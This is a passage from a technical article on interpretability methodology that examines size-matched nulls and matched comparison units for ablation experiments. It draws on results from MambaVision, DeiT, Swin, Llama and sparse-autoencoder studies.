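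Neither null removes anything. The network still receives all of x, with a disturbance added, whereas the real ablation deletes the unit's information about the input. The *content effect* is the difference in damage:

C = damage from the real ablation − damage from the size-matched null

If C is positive, the ablation does more harm than a scrambled change of the same size. If C is near zero, the size and location of the change are enough to explain the damage. If C is negative, the scrambled change does more harm than the ablation.

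The table applies these definitions to zeroing the first two channels of x = (8, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1), whose state norm is 9.38.

| Change added | Vector afterwards | Displacement | State norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablation: −8 and −3 in the first two channels | (0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 8.54 | 3.87 |
| Same change moved to the last two channels | (8, 3, 3, 2, −7, −2) | 8.54 | 11.79 |
| Same change swapped within the first two | (5, −5, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 8.54 | 8.06 |
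| Sign of the first entry flipped | (16, 0, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 8.54 | 16.46 |

The displacement is always 8.54, but the state norm ranges from 3.87 to 16.46. The squared norm after the change is 88 + 2 x·Δ + 73, so it depends on x·Δ. Zeroing makes x·Δ as negative as the removed channels allow (−73 here), and the squared norm falls from 88 to 15. Moving the change to the last two channels makes x·Δ only −11, and the squared norm rises to 139. Relative to the unmodified run, RMSNorm would scale the untouched third channel by 2.42 after the ablation and by 0.80 after the null. A content effect can therefore include damage from rescaling, unless the experimenter freezes the normalizer in both runs.

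This matters less when the change is small compared with the whole vector. The largest change Kousar and Zia made in their smallest model was 30 percent as long as the residual stream. A scrambled change of that length, at right angles to the stream, would lengthen the stream by about 4 percent.

### The MambaVision study

MambaVision is an image classifier that combines two kinds of *mixer*, the part of a block that moves information between positions in the image. Mamba mixers scan the image patches in sequence, while attention mixers compare patches directly. Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of the model (T, S and B) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They replaced the output of one mixer at a time with its mean and compared the damage with that from ten shuffled nulls per block. They ran the same test on two attention-only models: DeiT-Small, which keeps one resolution throughout,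 and Swin-T, which lowers its resolution in stages, as MambaVision does.

MambaVision-T has six mixers of each kind and gets 82.19 percent of the images right. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost in five of the twelve cases.

| Block | Mixer | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | attention | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 | attention | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
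| L2B0 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| L3B3 | attention | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Removing L2B4 did the most damage of any block, and the drop was far too large to be chance (p < 10⁻³⁸), so an ordinary ablation test would identify it as the most important block. But the scrambled change did at least as much damage, and so did sign flips, which caused a drop of 1.35 points. Neither difference from the real ablation remained significant after correction for testing twelve blocks.

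Only L3B3 had a significant content effect against the shuffled null, and it ranked eighth of the twelve blocks by damage from removal. A researcher who selected the top-ranked blocks by removal damage would probably have missed the only block with good evidence that its content matters.

Averaged over all twelve blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.049 to +0.024. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two kinds of damage are equal, since a small or noisy experiment would also produce one. Kousar and Zia therefore ran an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90 percent interval to lie within a margin around zero. They set the margin at ±0.10 points after a pilot with one permutation and before the runs with ten. The 90 percent interval was −0.044 to +0.016, so the average effect passed. The two larger models also passed.

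The margin of 0.10 points is reasonable. Across permutations, the null damage for a single block typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points and a range of 0.17, so a content effect below 0.10 is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the scrambling. But an average effect can also fall within the margin because effects of opposite sign cancel, or because removing a block does little damage in the first place. Cancellation was large in Swin-T, where the average content effect was only +0.07 points although single blocks ranged from −1.25 to +1.01.

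### How much of the damage is content?

To allow for the small damage in MambaVision, Kousar and Zia also calculated a *content share*,

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

where the sums run over the blocks of a model, d is the damage from the real ablation of a block, and v is the part of C² that sampling noise alone would produce. If R is 0, the nulls reproduce the damage of every block. If R is 1, the content effects are about as large as the damage.

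| Model | Mean damage per block | Average C | Largest C, ignoring sign | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The two attention-only models show that the method can detect content, because the null does not always match the real ablation. In DeiT-Small, removing the second layer caused a 9.66-point drop, compared with 5.44 for its null, a content effect of 4.22 points. Seven of the model's twelve layers had significant effects, and in five of those the real ablation did more damage than the null. In Swin-T, eight of twelve blocks had significant effects, and the real ablation did more damage in six.

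The content share is harder to interpret. MambaVision-T and Swin-T have nearly the same value, so, as Kousar and Zia point out, the comparison does not show that MambaVision's blocks lack content effects that Swin-T's blocks have. Removing one of MambaVision's blocks does little damage of any kind. The estimates for MambaVision are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for MambaVision-T runs from 0.06 to 0.31, and the value for MambaVision-B is no higher than noise could produce.

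R squares each content effect, so a layer where the shuffled null did more damage than the real ablation counts the same as one where the ablation did more damage by the same amount. DeiT-Small's R of 0.91 therefore does not mean that content caused 91 percent of the damage. Its largest content effect, 8.75 points, comes from the first layer, where the shuffled null did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4. Recalculating R from the published results without that layer gives about 0.46.

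Swin-T's low share also depends heavily on its first block. Removing that block caused a drop of 6.65 points, and the null caused nearly as large a drop, so the block contributes 70 percent of R's denominator and almost nothing to its numerator. Without it, R is about 0.43. Most of the gap between Swin-T and DeiT-Small therefore comes from one unusual block in each, and the individual content effects are a better guide than either total.

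The result also depends on how damage is measured. In MambaVision-T, the real ablations and the nulls changed the probability of the correct class by different amounts for almost every block, but they lowered that class's rank among the thousand answers by nearly the same amount. Kousar and Zia infer that the blocks affect the model's confidence in block-specific ways, with little effect on how it ranks the answers.

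These results apply to clean images at the usual resolution. With random noise added to 10,000 images, removing the Mamba mixer L2B0 lowered performance by 4.07 points more than its null did, while removing L2B4 lowered it by 4.02 points less than its null did. A block's content may therefore be important on degraded images even if it seems to matter little on clean ones.

Unsuitable replacement means can also hide a content effect. On images of 384 × 384 pixels, instead of the usual 224 × 224, the average effect was +0.23 points when the researchers recalculated the means at the new resolution and −0.005 points when they reused the old means. An unsuitable mean adds the same kind of disturbance to the ablation and the null, which obscures the difference between them. The tests on noisy images used means from clean images, so they may have this problem too.

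### Fragile positions

L2B4's position may explain why removing it does so much damage, if its content does not. Kousar and Zia compared the damage with the length of each change relative to the residual stream at that point. Among the attention mixers, damage from the null rose almost linearly with relative size, by 5.4 points of accuracy per unit of relative size. L2B4 received the largest change of any block, 0.30 of the stream's length, and had the largest drop in accuracy.

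The size of a change doesn't fully determine its effect, because some positions are more sensitive than others. L2B5, an attention position, and L2B1, a Mamba position, both received changes of about 0.19. Removing L2B5 lowered performance by 0.58 points and removing L2B1 lowered it by 0.08, and their nulls differed by a similar amount (0.62 and 0.11). The attention position was several times as sensitive as the Mamba position, even to a change that carried no useful information.

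In MambaVision, ablating attention generally does more damage than ablating Mamba, but the nulls produce much the same ranking of blocks (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the ranking is poor evidence about what either kind of mixer computes. Depth alone could explain why the attention positions are more fragile, because all the Mamba mixers in each stage come before all the attention mixers. To separate the effects of depth and mixer type, researchers would need models with the mixers in a different order.

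### Removing groups of blocks

Size-matched nulls give a very different result when a researcher removes many blocks together. The table shows the points of accuracy that MambaVision-T lost.

| Mixers ablated | Sum of the six separate losses | All six together | Null, separate permutations | Null, shared permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |

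The last two columns differ because changes from several blocks add up in the residual stream. Two changes of lengths 3 and 4 have a combined length of 7 if they point the same way, but 5 if they are at right angles. The real changes may partly point the same way, and scrambling each block's change separately destroys that alignment. In the last column, Kousar and Zia used one permutation for all the blocks in a stage. Applying the same permutation to two vectors preserves the angle between them, so this *aligned null* matches both the size of each change and how the changes combine within a stage.

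Alignment explains some of the damage, since the aligned null for attention caused a loss of 7.81 points, compared with 4.22 without alignment. Removing the attention mixers caused a loss of 20.58 points, 12.77 more than the aligned null (95 percent interval, 12.45 to 13.09). This difference, the content effect, was 2.10 points for the Mamba mixers. Both larger MambaVision models also had large group effects relative to aligned nulls, including 5.50 and 8.00 points for attention.

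The researchers conclude that a group of mixers of the same kind is a better unit to study in this model than a single block. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't show how much any one member contributes, so it doesn't prove that the network needs L2B4's own output. The best evidence about L2B4 comes from removing blocks in pairs. Removing it together with its neighbour L2B5 did much more damage than the two separate removals added together, and the excess was 0.84 points larger than under an aligned null. For the three other pairs tested with nulls, most of the excess disappeared once the researchers kept the changes aligned.

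The changes also match in size only where they enter the network. By the end of the last block, ablating the attention mixers had moved the residual stream by 0.47 of its length, compared with 0.29 for the aligned null. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the network amplifying the loss of content. The later blocks also behave differently in the two runs, since all six attention mixers still respond to the image under the null and none does under the ablation.

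### When the null is too harsh

In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling did about seven times as much damage as the ablation it was meant to match. Shuffling can move a large change into a channel that normally holds small values. In the six-channel example, it changes one channel's value from 1 to −7. The total displacement matches the ablation's, but the later layers receive a value in that channel unlike any they received in training.

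Sign flips avoid this because they change each channel as much as the real ablation would. In MambaVision-T they led to the same conclusion as shuffling, with an average content effect of −0.005 points, and the two nulls ranked the blocks similarly (correlation 0.91). Overloaded channels therefore can't explain why the nulls did so much damage in that model. The published comparison for DeiT-Small uses only shuffling, so the −8.75 for its first layer is probably due more to the null than to the layer.

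An experimenter can check for the problem in advance by measuring how unevenly the change is spread over channels. Measuring the unit's output instead can mislead, because the output can be much more uneven than the change. In L2B4, the largest channel of the mixer's output was over nine times the median, but the largest channel of the change was only about twice the median. The large values hardly varied between images, so mean ablation cancelled most of the imbalance.

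Sign flips have their own weakness, because about half of the entries keep their original sign, and in those channels the null is identical to the real ablation. If one channel makes up most of the change, a sign flip gives a result close to either the ablation or its opposite. For example, with the change (−8, −3), a quarter of draws are the ablation itself, and another quarter have a cosine of 0.75 with it. Kousar and Zia therefore use sign flips as a check on shuffling, not as a replacement.

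*SteerCheck* (2026) gives a similar warning about steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to alter its behaviour. It builds a null by randomly flipping the signs of the example pairs used to calculate the direction. The null can still resemble the original direction, so *SteerCheck* measures how much alignment remains. Experimenters who use sign flips on an ablation can likewise report the cosine between Δ and each null.

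Resampling tests the null hypothesis by replacing activations with realistic values. When Kousar and Zia resampled each block's output, the blocks ranked by damage in almost the same order as under mean ablation (a correlation of 0.96), and L2B4 again came first. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven blocks and less for none. This is expected if damage depends on position and the size of the change, because resampling moves the activations about 1.41 times as far as mean ablation. This difference in size also means that resampling can't show that the real ablation and a change of equal size do equal damage.

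Using a single permutation can also give misleading results. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of +1.65 points with one permutation, but an average of +0.32 with ten. In MambaVision-B, three blocks seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, but these shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 with more permutations.

Even ten permutations may be too few for some blocks, such as the first block of Swin-T. The damage from its null had a standard deviation of 1.32 points between permutations, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.42 points. Kousar and Zia count the block's effect of +0.32 points as significant, but their interval accounts only for the choice of images. If it also accounted for the choice of permutations, the effect would be well within the range of chance. For MambaVision-T, accounting for both makes little difference and widens the intervals for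 single blocks by at most 11 percent.

### When the null is too mild

A random change may also do too little damage, because many directions have little effect on later layers. This problem arose in tests of sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions of activation vectors are never exact. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether these errors do more harm than random ones. He replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the effect on next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points.

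This looked like a serious fault in the autoencoders, but Gurnee also suggested that random points might be a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction has little overlap with the directions that matter.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested that explanation. They generated artificial activations with the same means and the same correlations between channels as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the change. These changes did more damage than changes of the same length in uniformly random directions. Compared with these changes instead of random ones, the reconstruction errors no longer stood out as unusually harmful, though the match varied from layer to layer.

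The same objection applies to shuffled channels, because shuffling breaks the correlations between them. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that any direction the later layers are especially sensitive to will count as content. This is a bigger concern for the positive effects in DeiT-Small and Swin-T than for MambaVision, where the null, though possibly mild, did as much damage as the ablation.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that subtracting the current activation did more damage than other changes of the same size. An ablation always subtracts something the network has just computed, while a scrambled change usually doesn't. Subtracting part of a vector also tends to shorten it, as in the drop from 9.38 to 3.87 above, so some of the extra damage could come from normalization rather than lost information.

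### Dividing by size instead

Dividing the damage by the displacement seems a simpler way to allow for size. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, recommends this for ablations of single autoencoder features and shows that it can reverse a result. The displacement was about 3.6 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. Noël compared the rarest trained features with features of similar frequency in an autoencoder with random directions. The ratio of trained to random effects was 0.68 before division by displacement, which made the trained features seem less important, and 1.69 afterwards, which made them seem more important. Both results were statistically significant.

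The reversal shows that raw effects can't be compared when the changes differ in size, but dividing each effect by its displacement corrects for this only if damage grows in proportion to displacement. Lee and Heimersheim found that KL divergence typically stays nearly flat for small changes and then rises more steeply. If damage grew with the square of displacement, a change four times as large would do sixteen times the damage and would still look four times as harmful after division. A size-matched null doesn't require the assumption of proportionality because it compares each change with others of the same size.

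### From whole blocks to chosen channels

Kousar and Zia changed every channel of a block's output, but a test of top-ranked channels changes only a few. The experimenter must decide which channels the scrambled change may affect, and that choice determines what the null tests.

*Scrambling within the chosen set* keeps the change in the same channels and tests whether its pattern across them matters. It works poorly for very small sets, because two channels allow only one other order. Sign flips give more variety (2ᵏ patterns for k channels), but some of them will closely resemble the original.

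*Moving the change to other channels* in the same layer tests whether it matters which channels are changed, which is closer to the usual claim about a ranking. This null is also the most likely to overload the channels that receive the change, because high-scoring channels often have the largest activations. Using only channels with a similar usual range reduces the risk, if there are enough of them. If there are none, as with massive activations, this null can't distinguish the effect of which channels are changed from the effect of how large their activations are.

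*Borrowing the change from another input* keeps both the channels and their usual correlations. The experimenter calculates the change that mean ablation would make on a different input, rescales it to the length of the change for the current input, and adds it to the current activations. The values are realistic, as in resampling, and the size matches exactly. This method is unsuitable for zero ablation of nearly constant channels. A channel that is always close to 8 changes by about −8 on every input, so the control would repeat the ablation.

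If the chosen channels lie in several layers, the scrambled change in each layer needs to be as long as the real change in that layer. *Mode Dynamics* (2026), which studies how weights change during training, uses a control that lacks this property. It applies one fixed shuffle with random signs to every weight update, which preserves the length of each update and the angles between them. But the shuffle also moves changes between layers, including into parts of the network that are irrelevant to the question, so *Mode Dynamics* warns that the control does not match the size of the change in each layer. For channels in the residual stream, applying the same permutation within every layer avoids this problem and keeps the changes aligned across layers.

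Removing the same number of channels or directions can change a model's activations by very different amounts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a small set of directions from a language model's residual stream and compares the result with removing the same number of random directions at the same layers. In a stream with 5,120 channels, k random directions contain only about k/5,120 of the activation's squared length, far less than the chosen directions contained. The paper acknowledges that its control does not match the amount removed and that it used a single random draw. A size-matched control would add a scrambled change of the same length as the change caused by removing the chosen directions, and would repeat this with many draws.

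## Choosing comparison units: random, low-scoring and magnitude-matched

A size-matched null adds an artificial change that no unit would normally make. An experimenter can instead ablate other real units in the same way as the top-ranked ones and compare the damage. The comparison is fair only if those units resemble the tested ones in everything except what they encode, and the usual choices differ a good deal in how closely they meet this condition. The table lists them from least to most strict. A comparison set rules out an explanation only if ablating the top-ranked units still does clearly more damage than ablating the set.

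| Comparison set | Explanation it rules out | What could still explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring units | The score has nothing to do with damage | The low-scoring units are unusually small or inactive |
| Random units, same number | Losing any k units does this much damage | Layer, activation size |
| Random units, same number and layers | Those layers are unusually sensitive | Activation size |
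| Units with similar activation sizes | Large activations do the damage, whatever they encode | How the separate changes add up |
| Units with the same total norm removed | The total amount of signal removed does the damage | The number of units, and how sensitive later layers are to each direction |

### Low-scoring units

Low-scoring units are a weak baseline when the score rises with activation size, because zeroing them barely changes the activations. Suppose a layer has twelve channels with typical activations of 20, 12, 11, 9.5, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is mean absolute activation. Zeroing the top two moves the activation vector by √(20² + 12²), or 23.3, while zeroing the bottom two moves it by 0.54. If damage were simply proportional to displacement, zeroing the top pair would do 43 times as much damage as zeroing the bottom pair. Zeroing two randomly chosen channels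 typically moves the vector by about 12.3, so the top pair would do only 1.9 times as much damage as a random pair.

If scores can be negative, "lowest" is also ambiguous. The bottom of the ranking then holds units that work against the behaviour, and the units with the least influence are near zero. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, tested both kinds of unit. They looked for attention heads that two small Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and scored each head by

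R = β·v / ‖v‖ = ‖β‖ cos θ

where β is the part of the head's contribution that differs from its average, v is the direction that favours the correct label over the others, and θ is the angle between them. Doubling β doubles the score. A head near zero may therefore have a small output or one that points sideways, but a strongly negative head must have a large one.

The researchers selected a circuit of high-scoring heads, about 63 of the 512 in the smaller model and 53 of the 672 in the larger, and replaced each head's output with its mean. They then did the same to an equal number of other heads in each model. The table gives the accuracy lost on Indonesian, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

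| Heads ablated | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring circuit | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Negative scores | 3.9 | 31.3 |
| Scores near zero | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 14.1 | 4.3 |

Ablating the circuit did the most damage in every comparison, and also had the strongest average effect when the researchers used zero ablation. But the size of the difference depends on the baseline. In the smaller model, ablating the circuit did 30 times as much damage as ablating near-zero heads, but less than four times as much as ablating random ones. An experimenter who had compared the circuit only with near-zero heads would have greatly overstated the result.

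In the larger model, the order of the baselines reversed. Ablating random heads did the least damage of any baseline, and ablating heads with negative scores did more than half as much damage as ablating the circuit. Large outputs could explain the damage from the negative-scoring heads, but ablating such heads in the smaller model did almost no damage. Nur'aini and colleagues matched the sets only by number of heads, so their results can't separate the effects of score, size and layer.

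### Random units of equal number

Random units are a better baseline because they include large and small units in their usual proportions. An experimenter should draw many sets, since a single one may contain an unusually important unit. The spread of the results matters more than their mean. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* reports that zeroing the 140 illusion-sensitive channels had 8.3 times the average effect of the 500 random sets, although its published percentages give a ratio of 9.3. Either ratio means little, because the random mean is close to zero and a small change in it would alter the ratio greatly. The random sets had a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the effect of the selected channels was about three standard deviations above the random mean, but the researchers chose those channels using the same images.

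The selected set is more than a quarter of the layer's 512 channels. If the random sets came from the whole layer, each shared about 38 channels with the selected set on average, which would make the baseline harsher than intended. Drawing from the other 372 channels avoids this overlap.

Activation size could still explain the effect. The score divides the mean difference in a channel's activation between two image regions by the standard deviation of that difference, so doubling the channel's activations leaves the score unchanged. But the researchers measured the effect as a raw difference in activation later in the network, and channels with large activations can change that difference more than channels with small ones.

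Splitting the tested set can leave the compared groups with different numbers of units. The same paper zeroed the channels in another layer and measured the squared error this caused in the reconstructed image. Zeroing all 140 channels caused 9 to 14 percent less error than zeroing random ones. Zeroing only the subgroup that responds more strongly to the first of the two image regions caused 57 to 61 percent less, and the paper concludes that these channels have unusually little influence on the output.

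That subgroup seems to have only 56 channels, but the published results compare it with the same random average as the full set. If the random sets had 140 channels, removing only 56 should cause about 60 percent less error, because squared errors from unrelated changes roughly add up. The subgroup may therefore be quite ordinary. By the same reasoning, removing the other 84 channels should have caused about 40 percent less error than removing the random sets. The error ranged from 8 percent less to 1 percent more, so these channels had more influence than their number would suggest.

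### Random units from the same layers

Some layers contain units whose removal damages almost everything, and a random sample from the whole model may or may not include them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed many groups of attention heads and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five heads with the largest estimated contributions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered average accuracy on four general tests by only 1.0 point. Two of the model's 1,024 heads, in layers 15 and 16, accounted for most of the loss on GSM8K.

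But removing certain other heads does more damage to maths. Zeroing either of two heads in layer 1 lowered average maths accuracy by about 81 points, and also lowered performance on programming and general questions. Bair and colleagues call such heads *universal heads* and leave them out of the sets they test. An experimenter who does this also has to remove them from the pool of comparison heads. Otherwise the random sets can include universal heads while the tested set cannot, and the comparison is unfair.

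Universal heads also make the results depend heavily on the number of draws. A random set of five heads from Llama-3.1-8B includes at least one of the two universal heads about 1% of the time. Ten random sets will probably miss both, while about five in 500 will contain one and could show a drop of around 80 points. Drawing only from the layers that hold the tested heads would exclude both universal heads here, so the random ablations would do less damage on average. If a top-ranked head were in layer 1, the same rule would make the random ablations much more damaging.

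This might explain part of the reversal in the Indonesian study, which used two of the models that Bair and colleagues examined. Bair and colleagues found four universal heads in Llama-3.2-1B and three in Llama-3.2-3B. If none of these belonged to the circuit, a random set would include at least one about 45 percent of the time in the smaller model and 23 percent in the larger. Nur'aini and colleagues averaged over only four seeds, so ablating random heads could have looked harmful in one model and harmless in the other by chance. But they used mean ablation, which may do less damage than zeroing when applied to universal heads.

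### A matching procedure

Matching on activation size requires more work than drawing at random, and the right measure of size depends on the replacement value. For a unit with activation aᵢ and replacement rᵢ, a suitable measure is the typical displacement

sᵢ = √(average over inputs of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²)

Magnitude-matched units are units whose activations change by a similar root mean square amount when ablated. This amount is the root mean square of the activation under zero ablation and its standard deviation under mean ablation, so a unit with a large but nearly constant activation needs different comparison units for each method. For an attention head, the change is measured by the length of the difference between the head's original and ablated output vectors.

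The procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the tested units, the replacement values and the inputs, and measure sᵢ for every unit of the same kind in the same layers. Use the token positions at which the ablation will act, because a channel can be enormous at one token and ordinary at the next.
2. Remove the tested units from the pool, along with any units that the selection rule excluded, such as universal heads.
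3. For each tested unit, list the units in its layer whose sᵢ is within 10 percent of its own. If there are fewer than about ten, widen the tolerance to 20 percent. If there are still very few, record the unit as unmatched.
4. Draw one unit from each list without using any unit twice. This gives a set with the same number of units, the same layers and similar individual sizes.
5. Measure the displacement that ablating the whole set produces, and keep the set if this is within 5 percent of the displacement from the tested units.
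6. Repeat until there are 500 different sets, or at least 100 if each evaluation is expensive. Ablate each one and record the damage, the displacement and the state norm.
7. Report how many tested units had matches, and repeat the main ablation on those units alone, so that both sides of the comparison leave out the same ones.

These tolerances have no standard values, but they limit how much of the difference in damage size can explain. If damage grows with the square of displacement, a 10 percent mismatch changes the damage by about 21 percent, and a 5 percent mismatch changes it by about 10 percent. Su and colleagues used a 5 percent tolerance when searching for peers of massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* used 3 percent when matching changes in a token's root mean square.

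In the twelve-channel example, suppose the tested channels are the ones with activations of 11 and 9. Zeroing them gives a displacement of 14.2. The channels at 12 and 9.5 are each within 10 percent of one of the tested channels, but zeroing them gives a displacement of 15.3. That is nearly 8 percent too large, so the pair fails the check in step 5. Units that match well individually can still match poorly as a set, here because both errors go in the same direction. The mismatch can be greater for attention heads, whose outputs can reinforce or cancel one another.

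The example also shows how few comparison sets may be available. With three candidates for each of two tested units, there are at most nine sets, so drawing 500 times would only repeat them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* requires at least ten channels in each group before it reports a difference, because clean separations in smaller samples had twice disappeared with more data.

### Matching the total norm

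Experimenters can also match only the total magnitude and let the number of units vary. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* does this for sparse autoencoder features. The study compares a language model's runs when it answers a question directly and when it writes out its reasoning first. It removes the features active in both cases from the direct run and measures how much the probability of the answer falls.

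Across five models and four sets of questions, removing these shared features nearly always had an effect close to the largest of any set tested. Removing unshared features had almost no effect, whether they were an equal number chosen at random or a set whose combined contribution had the same norm as that of the shared features. The total amount of signal removed therefore can't explain the result.

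The study also removed the same number of features with the largest activations, which had a slightly greater effect than removing the shared features. It takes this as evidence that shared features are nearly as important as the largest ones, even though they were not selected for size. But a feature that is active in both runs may well be among the most active in each, in which case the two sets would mostly overlap. The norm-matched comparison is better evidence because it uses entirely different features.

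This method's weakness is that the pool of comparison features may be too small. Suppose the two runs have equally many active features and share a fraction J of all the features active in either. The unshared features of the direct run then make up (1 − J)/2 of the total. If J is above one third, there are fewer of these than shared features, so the experimenter can't match the number of shared features. Matching the norm may be even harder, because the unshared features may also be weak. A match made from many weak features also spreads the change over many directions, and later layers may be less sensitive to those directions than to a few strong ones.

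### Matching the wrong property

A matched control is useful only if it matches the property that could explain the measured effect. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained small networks to solve six physical equations, such as the heat equation, and used sparse autoencoders to split each network's last hidden layer into 512 features. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they removed the feature that tracked it best to see whether the effect was confined to a small part of the space and time covered by the solution.

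For comparison, they removed the ten features closest to the tested one by

|difference in mean activation| + |difference in direction length|

The second term is always zero because the autoencoder fixes the length of every feature's direction at 1, so features are matched on mean activation alone. The matching also sets no maximum distance, so the ten nearest features count as matches however far away they are.

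Mean activation is the wrong property for this measurement. The layer feeds directly into the output through fixed weights, so removing feature k changes the output at each point by

Δu = zₖ × (W·dₖ)

where zₖ is the feature's activation at that point, dₖ is its direction and W holds the output weights. Only zₖ varies from point to point. The share of the points that contains most of the effect thus depends entirely on where the feature is active, and multiplying all its activations by ten wouldn't change it. A feature with activation 1 at every one of 100 points and a feature with activation 100 at a single point both have a mean of 1. They would count as a perfect match, although the first spreads its effect everywhere and the second confines it to one point. To test whether alignment with a physical quantity matters, the experimenter would have to match features on how often they are active.

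The results also give little support to the claim that tested features have more concentrated effects. Patil and colleagues measured the smallest fraction of the points that contains 80 percent of the effect, then subtracted the average for the ten matched controls from the value for the tested feature. A negative difference therefore means that the tested feature's effect is more concentrated. The average differences were −0.025 and −0.013 for two of the equations, but positive for the other four, reaching +0.125. Patil and colleagues count the positive values as successes, which contradicts their definition. Unless the published signs are reversed, the controls had more concentrated effects for most of the equations.

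### An effect that seemed unique to one channel

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* gives the clearest example of a conclusion that changed with the choice of comparison units. The study tracked the channel with the largest activation in a small language model (51 million parameters) during training. The researchers measured this channel at the *sink token*, usually the first token in the text, which receives attention that would be no more useful on any other token.

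They first tested whether training keeps this channel at a certain size. At a saved point in training, they multiplied all the weights that write to the channel by 0 or by 2, then resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. The channel grew back after they removed it, and it shrank again after they doubled it during the phase in which large activations were already declining. A random channel responded more weakly, so training seemed to regulate the largest channel in particular.

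The researchers chose the "random" channel because its incoming weights were closest in norm to those of the largest channel. But weights of the same norm can produce very different activations, depending on how well they line up with their inputs, and this channel's activations were much smaller. The control matched weight norm but not activation size, so activation size could still explain the result.

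The researchers then compared two changes that increased the root mean square of the sink token's vector by the same amount. One doubled the largest channel alone. The other enlarged the top sixteen channels, which altered the vector's direction only about one eleventh as much. After 300 more steps, training had removed 73 percent of the excess in the first case and 71 percent in the second, compared with only about 20 percent for the small random channel.

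The nearly equal figures suggest that training responds to the total size of the token's vector rather than to that one channel. The comparison is not entirely direct, though, because the top sixteen presumably include the largest channel. In another test, removing that channel reduced the root mean square by only about 5 percent, so it held roughly a tenth of the squared length, and the other fifteen channels probably supplied most of the excess in the joint test. The 20 percent may also measure something different, since the researchers describe recovery for single channels in terms of the channel's own size, not the whole vector's.

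These tests changed weights and let the model adapt during training, so they don't measure the damage from an ablation. The study's ablation test removed the largest channel and each of the six next largest in turn, and measured the gradient reaching the sink token. Theory predicts that this gradient is inversely proportional to the root mean square of the token's vector, so the product of the two should stay constant. The product was 0.94 with the largest channel removed and between 0.89 and 0.95 with each of the others removed, so the largest channel again did not stand out from the others.

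The same numbers are weak evidence for the theory itself. If 0.94 is relative to the intact model, as the description of the test suggests, the theory predicts 1. An unchanged gradient would give about 0.95, because the root mean square fell by 5 percent. The changes were too small to distinguish the two possibilities well, but the result fits an unchanged gradient better.

The choice of comparison units also matters for measurements made without an intervention. The normalization layer's learned gain for the largest channel fell to 0.69 during training. That is well below the median of about 1.25 for ordinary channels, but within the range of the eight largest channels, whose gains all lay between about 0.65 and 0.84.

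### When a unit has no peer

These comparisons were possible because the small model's channels ranged fairly smoothly in size. Longer training can open large gaps between channel sizes. The same study measured *isolation*, the largest ratio between neighbouring channels when the top fifteen are sorted by size. In Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 during training. From step 16,000 to the end, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length grew from 0.55 to 0.99. An experimenter who removes all three has no others of similar size to compare them with. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to models that still have comparable channels.

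Su and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched for entries to match massive activations. Four partial remedies are available, and each changes what the experiment tests:

- *Change the replacement value.* The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B varies little between inputs, so a peer for mean ablation is far easier to find than one for zero ablation. The comparison then covers only the channel's variation.
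- *Match the total norm with several units.* In the twelve-channel example, zeroing the channels at 12, 11, 9.5 and 6 together gives a displacement of 19.8, close to the 20 from zeroing the largest. Any extra damage from the four might be due to losing four separate signals.
- *Test an earlier checkpoint*, from before the gap opened. The result then applies to the network at that stage and may not hold for the finished one.
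- *Fit a trend.* The experimenter plots damage against size for the other units and checks whether the isolated unit lies above the curve. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* recommends fitting the curve only to channels well below the leading ones, since including the runners-up can bend it down and make the largest channel look exceptional. But this means extrapolating, and across a seventeenfold gap almost any curve is a guess.

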